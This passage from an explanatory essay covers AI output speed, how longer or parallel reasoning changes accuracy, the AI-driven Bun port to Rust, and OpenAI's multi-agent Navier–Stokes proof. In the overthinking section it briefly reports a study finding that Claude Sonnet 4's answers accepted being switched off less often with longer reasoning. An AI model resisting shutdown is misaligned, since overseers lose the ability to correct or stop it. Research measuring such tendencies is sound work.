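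He counted 500 tokens per minute as human speed, so his median is about 42 tokens per second and the upper figure is about 167. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the median in 2026 even at its standard speed, which is 6 to 15 times human speed by his definition, depending on whose measurement is used. At 750 tokens per second, it runs at 90 times human speed.

Steinhardt chose five times human speed because he expected little practical benefit from going faster. This makes sense if a person is reading the output, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs can use tokens much faster than anyone reads them. He also estimated that a provider could make a model k² times as fast by cutting throughput by a factor of k, so a model at five times human speed could reach 125 times if throughput fell to a fifth.

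His upper range now looks realistic, but he underestimated the price of extra speed on graphics chips, as Erdil's later cost estimates for DeepSeek-V3 show.

Steinhardt also warned against picturing his 2030 model as a "sped-up human", because it would fail at some tasks that people find easy and master some that they find hard. Comparing words per minute does not measure these differences.

### Finishing the same task

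A more direct test is to give people and machines the same task, require the same quality, and compare how long they take. The comparison includes time lost to waiting, mistakes and wasted text, however fast the machine produces output. It gives a ratio only if both can do the task.

The largest recent example comes from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many memory errors. In May 2026, he supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then unreleased, as they did most of the work. After 11 days, the new version passed Bun's whole test suite on all six supported platforms.

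Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. If he is right, the port took about a thirty-third of that time, with one engineer instead of three. But no team did it by hand, so this ratio compares a measured time with an estimate. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

The evidence on quality is better than the evidence on human time. The test suite makes more than a million checks, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the suite pass. He later found 19 new faults and fixed them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. The job took 45 days if it is counted from the start of the port to 17 June, which lowers the ratio from 33 to about 8. The lower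 ratio understates the machines' speed advantage if a port by hand would also have needed weeks of checks after passing the tests.

The port suited AI agents unusually well. The old code specified exactly what the new code should do, and the tests could find many of the mistakes without human help. A job with vaguer goals might give a very different ratio.

Sumner's token counts also show that output speed is a poor guide to how long a job takes. The agents wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, a combined average of about 730 per second. One uninterrupted stream on Ultrafast could produce as much. If all 64 agents had run the whole time, each would have averaged only 11 tokens per second, far below the standard speed of a single stream. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an account in a software newsletter, reports that writing the new code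 took about two days. Most of the remaining time went into getting it to compile and pass the tests.

If those 690 million tokens were ordinary English, one person would need about 18 years of full-time work to read them, six times the three person-years that Sumner estimates for doing the whole port by hand. The agents wrote far more than engineers would have needed to and still finished much sooner.

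Machines can also be slower than people at equal quality. A participant in the discussion of Erdil's post recalled that around 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than the best human players to match them. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at about Garry Kasparov's level at normal speed.

*Ultra Instinct* estimates that people in conversation react to each other five to ten times per second, whereas the language models of the time needed about half a second to begin a reply. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol takes almost two seconds to respond, even with reasoning switched off. At its highest reasoning setting, it would think for about 7 seconds before answering even on Ultrafast, which is a long pause in a conversation.

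The time to finish a job is the relevant comparison when deciding whether to give it to a machine, but the ratio from the Bun port shouldn't be applied to unrelated work. Words per minute are more useful to someone who has to read the results, since they show how quickly unread text will pile up. The component comparison is relevant mainly to long-range forecasts of how fast machines might become.

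## How much does a longer chain of thought improve an answer?

According to OpenAI's August figures, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol can write fourteen times as much reasoning as the standard version in the same time. Longer reasoning usually improves answers at first, but each further improvement takes more text than the last, and on some tasks accuracy falls if the model keeps going.

### Why writing out steps helps

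A transformer, the type of model behind almost all current chatbots, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer uses the output of the one below. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it computes its next token in 80 sequential steps, whether the question is easy or hard.

Some problems seem to need more sequential steps than a model's layers can do in one pass. One example is squaring a number, dividing by a large fixed number, keeping the remainder, and repeating this 500 times. For someone who doesn't know the fixed number's factors, no known method is much faster than doing the 500 squarings in order. A model that has to answer at once doesn't have enough layers to do this. If it writes down each remainder, it can read that remainder back as input and use all its layers again for the next squaring.

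Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the length of the chain affects which problems an idealised transformer can solve. With no intermediate tokens, it can solve only problems that can be solved by a circuit whose depth stays fixed however long the input is. A very short chain adds little. If the chain can grow in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can also carry out any procedure that moves between a fixed number of states, as a combination lock does. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of tractable problems.

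Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Roughly, a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can do any calculation that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on repeated squaring and similar tasks. Accuracy was much higher when the models could write out their steps, especially in models with few layers.

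These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The limits on transformers without a chain of thought also rest on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) draws on this theory to argue that many important problems, such as simulating physical systems or planning a long series of decisions, are "inherently serial", meaning that extra processors can't replace steps that depend on one another. It therefore recommends that developers increase the number of sequential steps as well as the amount of parallel calculation. If the paper is right, output speed matters a great deal for such problems, because it determines how many dependent steps a system can complete in an hour.

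*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) reports results that fit the theory. It tested DeepSeek's models on tasks built from logical functions, including XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer directly, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero as the tasks grew. It did better when it could write out its reasoning, though it still slipped on XOR. The reasoning model R1 stayed close to perfect. Because R1 was also trained differently, comparing V3 with and without written reasoning gives cleaner evidence for the effect of length.

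### Accuracy by length

OpenAI drew attention to the effect when it announced o1 in September 2024. Its chart showed that accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose fairly steadily each time the computing spent on an answer grew by the same factor. The compute axis had no numbers, so outsiders couldn't tell how much thinking each gain took.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues published a method that others could repeat. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 worked examples and controlled the length of its reasoning with "budget forcing". If the reasoning reached a set limit, the software ended it and made the model answer. If the model began to stop early, the software added the word "Wait" and let it continue. Forcing it to continue raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more of the 30 problems.

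*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives the usual rule of thumb:

accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. The handbook credits the rule to Snell and colleagues' *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). Under this rule, each doubling of the reasoning adds the same number of points. If a doubling adds 4 points, a model that has written 1,000 tokens needs another 1,000 to gain 4 points, while one that has written 16,000 needs another 16,000. The rule has to fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

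*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used budget forcing to measure where longer thinking fails. The table gives its results for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Tokens of reasoning | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 54.8% |
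| 16,000 | 54.9% | 53.1% |

The first two doublings add about 7 to 9 points each. The third adds 1 point on the AIME and loses nearly 2 on GPQA. The exact figures are somewhat suspect, since a model that answers 60 AIME problems once each can score 36.7% or 38.3% but not 37.8%. The shape of the curve is more believable because other researchers find it too.

The best length for a chain of thought also depends on how hard the problem is. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on a mathematics test with five grades of difficulty peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

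### Effort settings in 2026

Companies rarely let users set the exact length of a commercial model's reasoning, so recent comparisons use the models' effort settings. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran 11 models at several settings on 820 new problems that combine everyday knowledge with reasoning. They measure ability in logits, the logarithm of the odds of success. Six models gained between 0.6 and 0.9 logits from low to high effort, about the gap between two leading models. On a problem where the log-odds of success rise one for one with ability, that gain would raise an expected score of 50% to between 65% and 71%.

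The first stretch of reasoning seems to matter most. Google's Gemma 4 31B performed about one logit worse with reasoning off than at medium effort. Raising GPT-5.4 Pro's effort one step above high improved its performance by only 0.012 logits, well within the margin of error.

Extra thinking also helped some kinds of problem more than others. Raising effort from medium to high produced an average gain of 0.26 logits on logical reasoning and about half that on problems that depend on knowledge of the world, where a model usually can't deduce a fact it doesn't know.

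Patel and colleagues also found that the number of tokens models wrote grew roughly exponentially with the difficulty of a problem. This is what one would expect if accuracy grows with the logarithm of length, although the models may have written more than they needed.

Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* lists GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other skills.

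| Effort | Estimated cost per task | Index score | Extra cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.18 | 51 | – |
| Medium | $0.29 | 56 | $0.02 |
| High | $0.43 | 57 | $0.14 |
| Xhigh | $0.63 | 59 | $0.10 |
| Max | $0.95 | 61 | $0.16 |

Half of the total gain comes from moving from low to medium effort. Scores keep rising after that, but more slowly. Dubach estimates that the whole test takes Sol about 88 hours of working time at high, 150 at xhigh and 270 at max, so going from high to max triples the time for four more points. OpenAI's own figures show a similar pattern on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields. Sol's best score is 53.6, and it scores only 1.7 points less at medium effort.

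GPT-6 Astra's results show a less clear trend. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. In the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max. With reasoning off, it scored 35.2%, about twice its score at low effort. In a second setup, which carries over the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

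So on this test, letting the model keep its earlier reasoning helped more than letting it think longer. OpenAI had reported a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the same games roughly tripled with these two features while it wrote fewer tokens. In the standard setup, Astra's run at max was also the cheapest, at $26,098 compared with $38,166 at low. Thinking more per move probably led to fewer wasted moves, and may even have reduced the total amount of text.

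### The value of a fourteenfold speed-up

If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling, the gain from a faster stream is easy to calculate. With the same waiting time, a stream 14 times as fast can write 14 times as many tokens:

log₂(14) ≈ 3.8 doublings

3.8 doublings × 4 points per doubling ≈ 15 points

The assumed gain of 4 points per doubling is reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol over its full range. From low to max effort, the cost per task rises by a factor of 5.3, or 2.4 doublings, and the index rises by 10 points, or about 4.2 points per doubling. Cost only approximates the length of the chain of thought because it also includes the text the model reads.

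The gain per doubling changes along the curve, which the average doesn't show. Between high and max, working time grows by 1.6 doublings and the score by 4 points, or about 2.5 points per doubling. At that rate, someone who already uses high effort would gain 9 or 10 points from 3.8 doublings. If we use the standard speeds that Artificial Analysis lists, the fast service is only six or seven times as fast, and the gain shrinks to about 7 points.

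Even that assumes the model can use the additional time. Sol's highest effort setting, max, takes about three times as long as high. On a stream 14 times as fast, a customer could get an answer at max in less than a quarter of the time they now wait for one at high. The answer would be about 4 index points better, and the rest of the speed-up would only shorten the wait.

When accuracy follows a logarithmic curve, a model that has to answer in half the time loses only the accuracy it gained from the last doubling, so customers with easy questions lose little by choosing a lower setting.

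### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Zhou and colleagues tracked each answer as the reasoning got longer. In one AIME problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had rechecked its count, decided it had counted some cases twice, and changed the answer to 198. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

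Researchers call this overthinking. The milder form only wastes tokens on questions the model has already answered correctly. In the more serious form, accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025) looked for the serious form. They didn't find it on ordinary arithmetic tests, so they designed tasks to provoke it.

In the simplest task, the model reads that it has, say, an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% on questions with five distracting statements. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3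 varied much less, and it improved with longer reasoning in one version of the code task.

o3 had a different weakness. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One says that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. o3 did better when extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

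In another task, the models predicted grades from students' habits. Hours of study predicted grades best. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

The decline in accuracy is more certain than its cause. In part of the study, Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. Because these answers were to the same question, the decline can't be explained by harder questions producing longer reasoning. But a model that has gone wrong early may write more because it is stuck, so the extra length could be a result of the error rather than its cause. Their other method, asking for different amounts of reasoning, avoids this problem and gave weaker and more mixed results.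 On logic puzzles, for example, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning allowance grew, whereas when the researchers set no allowance, its longer answers were consistently less accurate.

As reasoning increased, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and barely changed for R1. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy, so the Sonnet 4 result gives little support to a general rule.

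All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the same tasks on the leading models of 2026. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from coding and research tests:

- Stet's *Opus 4.7 Low Vs Medium Vs High Vs Xhigh Vs Max* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 did best at medium effort on 29 programming tasks. With so few tasks, one more success adds over 3 percentage points.
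- SitePoint reports that Claude Opus 5 peaked at medium effort on a coding test called FrontierCode, with 53.4% on the main set. The difference from high effort was within the error of measurement.
- FutureSearch, a firm that sells AI research tools, found that low effort matched or beat high effort for most models it tested. Claude 4.6 Opus was an exception, and FutureSearch thinks that the 4.6 models use the extra tokens to find and check sources, whereas most others spend them doubting good findings.

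These results are good evidence that the gains from longer reasoning flatten, but weak evidence that performance then declines. A technical fault can also look like a decline. Patel and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's raw average was lower at its top setting than at its "high" setting because 2.3% of its attempts failed. When they treated those failures as missing answers, the top setting had the higher average.

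Better training may reduce overthinking. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound, whose accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

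### Shorter reasoning as a source of speed

The time a model takes to answer grows almost in direct proportion to the answer's length. In *EdgeReasoning*, Kubwimana and Huang (2025) measured this on a small Nvidia computer for robots, where a 14-billion-parameter model took about 0.19 seconds per token, almost regardless of how much text came before.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in the Nvidia paper *DLER*, trained models to write less on mathematics problems by giving no reward for any answer longer than 4,000 tokens, even a correct one. Earlier attempts with the same rule had lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues blamed the training method, because at the start about half of the problems earned no reward in any of 16 attempts, and the model learned nothing from them. They replaced problems on which all 16 attempts got the same reward, changed how the algorithm compares rewards, and relaxed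 a limit that had held back learning on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

The study's smallest model has 1.5 billion parameters. Its average answer on the 2024 AIME shrank from 16,916 tokens to 3,551, and the time per request on one H100 chip fell from 58.99 seconds to 12.35. Accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. The model generated about 287 tokens per second in both cases, so the entire speed-up came from shorter answers.

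Much of the reasoning that the training removed was probably spent on problems the model would have got wrong anyway. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 245 steps when it got an AIME problem right and 736 when it got one wrong. Afterwards, the averages were 108 and 131.

The method at first lowered the AIME score of a stronger model with 8 billion parameters from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues recovered the loss only by blending some of the new weights into the original ones. The blended model scored 66.7% and used about half as many tokens as the original.

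The speedups from shorter reasoning and faster chips multiply. A chain of thought 4.8 times shorter, run on a service 14 times as fast, would finish 67 times sooner. Leading models may have less unnecessary reasoning to cut, however. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 at their own max settings while using fewer tokens, which suggests that OpenAI has already removed some of it.

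### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of canine life would produce a single human insight. Running a mind faster gives it more thoughts of the same kind, which doesn't help if no thought of that kind would solve the problem.

Longer thinking doesn't always make up for a small model's limited ability. Kubwimana and Huang gave several models 150 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters spent an average of 45 seconds on each question and got 38% right. An ordinary model with 7 billion parameters answered in 0.6 seconds and got 61%. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), which compared 19 open models, likewise concludes that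 more computation can't help a model solve problems beyond its "fundamental deductive horizon". That study ran each model in a single pass, so it shows where the models stopped succeeding, but a longer attempt might have solved more problems.

Snell and colleagues found that, with extra computation at the time of answering, a small model could beat one 14 times its size, provided the small model already solved problems of that kind some of the time. On the hardest problems, the extra computation helped very little.

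The theory of chain of thought is harder to reconcile with Vinge's view. With the same weights, a model can solve problems using a long chain that it can't solve without one, as DeepSeek V3 did on the logical tasks. In principle, a very simple processor with enough time and memory can run any program that a supercomputer can. By that reasoning, the dog lacks a useful program to run for its thousand years, and thinking faster wouldn't give it one.

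Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. Training is a form of rewiring, and DLER gives an idea of how much it can help. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored almost 5 points higher on the AIME while thinking for a fifth as long. But the 7-billion-parameter model, with the same training and answers of about the same length, scored 55.6%, compared with 34.4% for the smaller model. The larger model took about twice as long per answer, so given equal time, the smaller one could reason twice as long. At the rates measured for other models, that might add 4 to 9 points, which would close only part of the 21-point gap.

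## Can many copies thinking at once replace one that thinks longer?

A provider can add machines to run more copies of a model, but it can't remove the wait between one token and the next. A hundred copies do better on some problems than one copy with a much longer chain of thought, but on other problems all hundred fail.

### Trying the same problem many times

The simplest way to use many copies is repeated sampling, which means giving the model the same problem k times and keeping every answer. The software picks each token partly by chance, so the attempts differ. If each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

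chance that at least one attempt is right = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With enough hardware, the attempts run side by side and take only as long as the slowest one. The returns diminish as attempts are added. Slightly better than even odds take 35 attempts, while 99% takes 228.

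The formula applies to a single problem with a known p. A model that solves 2% of a set of problems may have a 4% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts at each would solve about 49% of the set, well short of 87%, and a million attempts would solve only 50%.

A longer chain of thought sometimes helps where p is zero. On the repeated-squaring problem, for example, a model that has to stop after 200 of the 500 steps will fail every time. A hundred copies that each stop after 200 steps will also fail, because each step needs the result of the one before it, so the copies can't divide the steps among themselves.

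### Picking the right answer

The 87% is the chance that at least one of the hundred answers is right. Someone still has to identify a right one, and a user who receives a hundred different answers may be no better off than before.

Majority voting picks the copies' most common answer. It needs no judge, and it can work even if most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are scattered enough that the right one is the most common. It fails when the copies tend to make the same mistake. The table shows the chance that the vote is right on a question with two possible answers.

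| Copies voting | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting favors the answer the model already tends to give. In the 2% example, the right answer would almost never win if the same mistake turned up in 10% of attempts. Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers, but two correct proofs or programs rarely have the same text.

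A learned judge, often called a reward model, is trained to score answers. It can pick out a rare right answer, but its mistakes limit how reliably it does so. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts with a 2% success rate, it accepts on average 1.9 right answers and 4.9 wrong ones, so an answer picked at random from those it accepts has only a 28% chance of being right. With 1,000 attempts, it accepts ten times as many of each, so the chance of picking a right one is still 28%.

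An exact verifier never accepts a wrong answer. For example, a computer can check a claimed factorisation just by multiplying the factors. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, provides exact verification once someone has stated the theorem correctly. With an exact verifier that also recognises every right answer, the user gets the full 87%. Software tests are close to exact but can miss errors, as they did in the Bun port.

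Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, measured how voting affects accuracy and token use. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, got 68.7% of the 2024 AIME problems right with one chain of thought per problem. With 32 chains and a vote, it got 80.1%, but the number of tokens rose from 0.6 million to 20.2 million. Accuracy thus rose 11.4 points over about five doublings of the token count, or about 2.3 points per doubling.

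This gain per doubling is smaller than what longer reasoning adds at first, but about the same as what it adds later. The model that Zhou and colleagues tested gained only 1 point on the AIME from its last doubling. The comparison is loose because the models differ. With enough hardware, a vote among 32 chains takes little longer than one chain, whereas a chain 32 times as long takes 32 times as long to run.

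### The overscaling curse

Many of the extra attempts are wasted. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. They chose among the answers by majority vote, with a learned judge, or with an ideal judge that always recognises a right answer, which gave 84 combinations of model, question set and selection method.

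For each combination, the shared budget was the number of attempts per question, up to 128, that gave the best overall score. The smallest number of attempts that gave each question its own best score was, on average, below the shared budget in 79 of the 84 combinations and less than half of it in 78. When Qwen3-4B's answers to 500 mathematics problems were chosen by vote, the average was only 6% of the shared budget.

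A minority of questions cause this. Accuracy on them keeps rising as the model makes more attempts, which raises the best shared budget. The model gets other questions right every time or wrong every time, whatever the budget. On still others, accuracy falls towards zero as attempts are added, because voting picks the most common answer and that answer is wrong.

The five exceptions all involve the learned judge on competition mathematics, where the best shared budget was smaller than the average of the questions' individual best budgets. One likely reason is that extra attempts gave the judge more wrong answers to overrate, which lowered the score on some questions.

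Wang and colleagues measure waste in hindsight. If a model never solves a question, they count one attempt as needed and the rest as redundant. Someone working on an unsolved problem can't know in advance that every attempt will fail, and may reasonably run thousands even though they will probably fail.

For ordinary questions, a small trained predictor estimated how many attempts to run, based on the model's internal state after the model had processed the question. This cut both running time and memory use by more than half, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. But the predictor learns from questions with known answers, so it would be hard to train one for open research problems.

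### The critical path

Copies can also divide a problem instead of each attempting all of it. The time this saves depends on the critical path, the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another. However many copies run, the job takes at least

critical path in tokens ÷ output speed

Suppose a solution takes 15,000 tokens. The model uses 3,000 to set up the problem, 10,000 to work through four separate cases of 2,500 each, and 2,000 to combine the results. If four copies work on the cases at the same time, the critical path is 3,000 + 2,500 + 2,000 = 7,500 tokens. At 54 tokens per second, the wait falls by half, from 278 seconds to 139.

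A fifth copy would have nothing to do. Even if the cases could be divided without limit, the other 5,000 tokens would still have to come in order, so the job could never run more than three times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If a share s of the work is sequential and k copies divide the rest evenly:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

The speed-up is smaller when the cases are uneven. If one case takes 5,500 tokens and the other three take 1,500 each, the critical path is 10,500 tokens and the speed-up is only 1.4, because three copies finish early and wait for the fourth. A higher output speed avoids this problem because it shortens every step on the path. On Ultrafast, the undivided job would take 20 seconds.

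### Splitting one chain of thought

People rarely know in advance which parts of a solution can run in parallel. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained Qwen3-8B to decide this for itself while it reasons:

1. The model reasons in the normal way until it finds parts that don't depend on one another.
2. It writes a short outline with a numbered entry for each part.
3. The surrounding software stops the model and sends out one request per entry. Each request starts a thread, which can read the reasoning so far but not the other threads.
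4. When every thread has finished, the software joins their text together, and the model reads all of it and continues.

The model can do this several times in one solution, but a thread can't split again.

Ordinary chains of thought contain no such outlines, so the researchers had to create examples. They used GPT-5 to find independent parts in chains written by Qwen3-8B and mark them as threads. This gave 959 good examples from 53,000 chains. After training on these, the model produced 17,491 correct parallel solutions of its own, which became further training material.

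In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model received 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of up to 0.2 for a critical path that was short compared with the total text. A wrong answer received no bonus, so the model couldn't raise its score by sacrificing accuracy for speed. The table compares the resulting model with a version of Qwen3-8B that had the same reinforcement learning but reasoned in one stream.

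| Test | Critical path, one stream | Critical path, threads | Accuracy, one stream | Accuracy, threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19,400 tokens | 16,900 | 78.3% | 79.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 24,600 | 24,000 | 61.6% | 60.5% |
| Minerva Math | 10,600 | 7,300 | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Average of six tests | 15,100 | 13,200 | 72.2% | 71.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the average critical path shrank by about an eighth. Each test's average speed-up ranged from 1.03 times on AIME 2025 to 1.53 times on Minerva Math, where many problems contain separate calculations or checks. One problem ran 3.56 times as fast.

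The average wait on 50 mathematics problems also fell only modestly, from 162 seconds on one graphics chip to 142 seconds on four. If all four chips were reserved throughout, finishing 12% sooner took about 3.5 times as much chip time. Lian and colleagues designed the method for users with plenty of spare computing power, and they attribute the limited gain to sequential reasoning, uneven threads and the overhead of managing them. Shorter reasoning can save much more. For example, Nvidia's DLER training cut a smaller model's answers to about a fifth of their length.

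### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The largest published example of copies working together comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, or blowup, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

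On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. OpenAI had been training the model behind the system since 28 August and describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. All the figures for the run come from OpenAI.

The effort began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set the model to work on every open Millennium problem and several others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flows last forever, and others that they can break down.

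The first success came on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can blow up without any outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

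A group of about 10,000 concurrent agents reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. Across all the problems, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion tokens.

These figures give a rough average speed for each agent:

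130 billion tokens ÷ 10,000 agents = 13 million tokens per agent

13 million tokens ÷ 316,800 seconds ≈ 41 tokens per second

This average is below even the lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed, 54 tokens per second, and far below Ultrafast's 750, which suggests that the scale of the run came from the number of agents rather than fast streams. The average is approximate because The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000. If 5,000 had been active on average, each would have written 82 tokens per second. Agents also spend time waiting for tools, so their speed while writing must have been higher than the average.

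One stream at 750 tokens per second would need about five and a half years to write 130 billion tokens. In 88 hours it could write about 238 million, less than 0.2% of the total. Even if OpenAI had used streams that fast, no sequence of dependent tokens in the run could have been longer than about 238 million tokens, so the agents must have written nearly all of the text in parallel.

It is unclear how many agents the proof required, because OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller group or with one agent that worked for longer. The Euler result took only about 100. The new model's better reasoning may have mattered as much as the number of agents. People also chose the easier problems, moved the agents and arranged the exchange of ideas, so the proof is not evidence that 10,000 copies can organise a project of this size without help.

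The cost limits who can repeat the experiment. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated it at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

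### Who deserves the credit

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent most of a year on related problems, with help from both companies' models. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released their own results, including a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force.

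Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work, and whether the drafts they kept in Codex had played a part. He also alleged that Bubeck had pushed to leave Alpöge off the author list because he works for a competitor, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and it acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first. It also points out that the two sets of proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result needs no outside force. OpenAI initially conceded that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the company has since said an internal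 investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. The differences between the proofs are some evidence against copying, but the models could still have picked up a useful hint about where to look, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

Both teams built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. According to Quanta Magazine, the pair had developed a way to construct blowups from an infinite series of layers, but their method required an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

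### Which version, and is the proof right?

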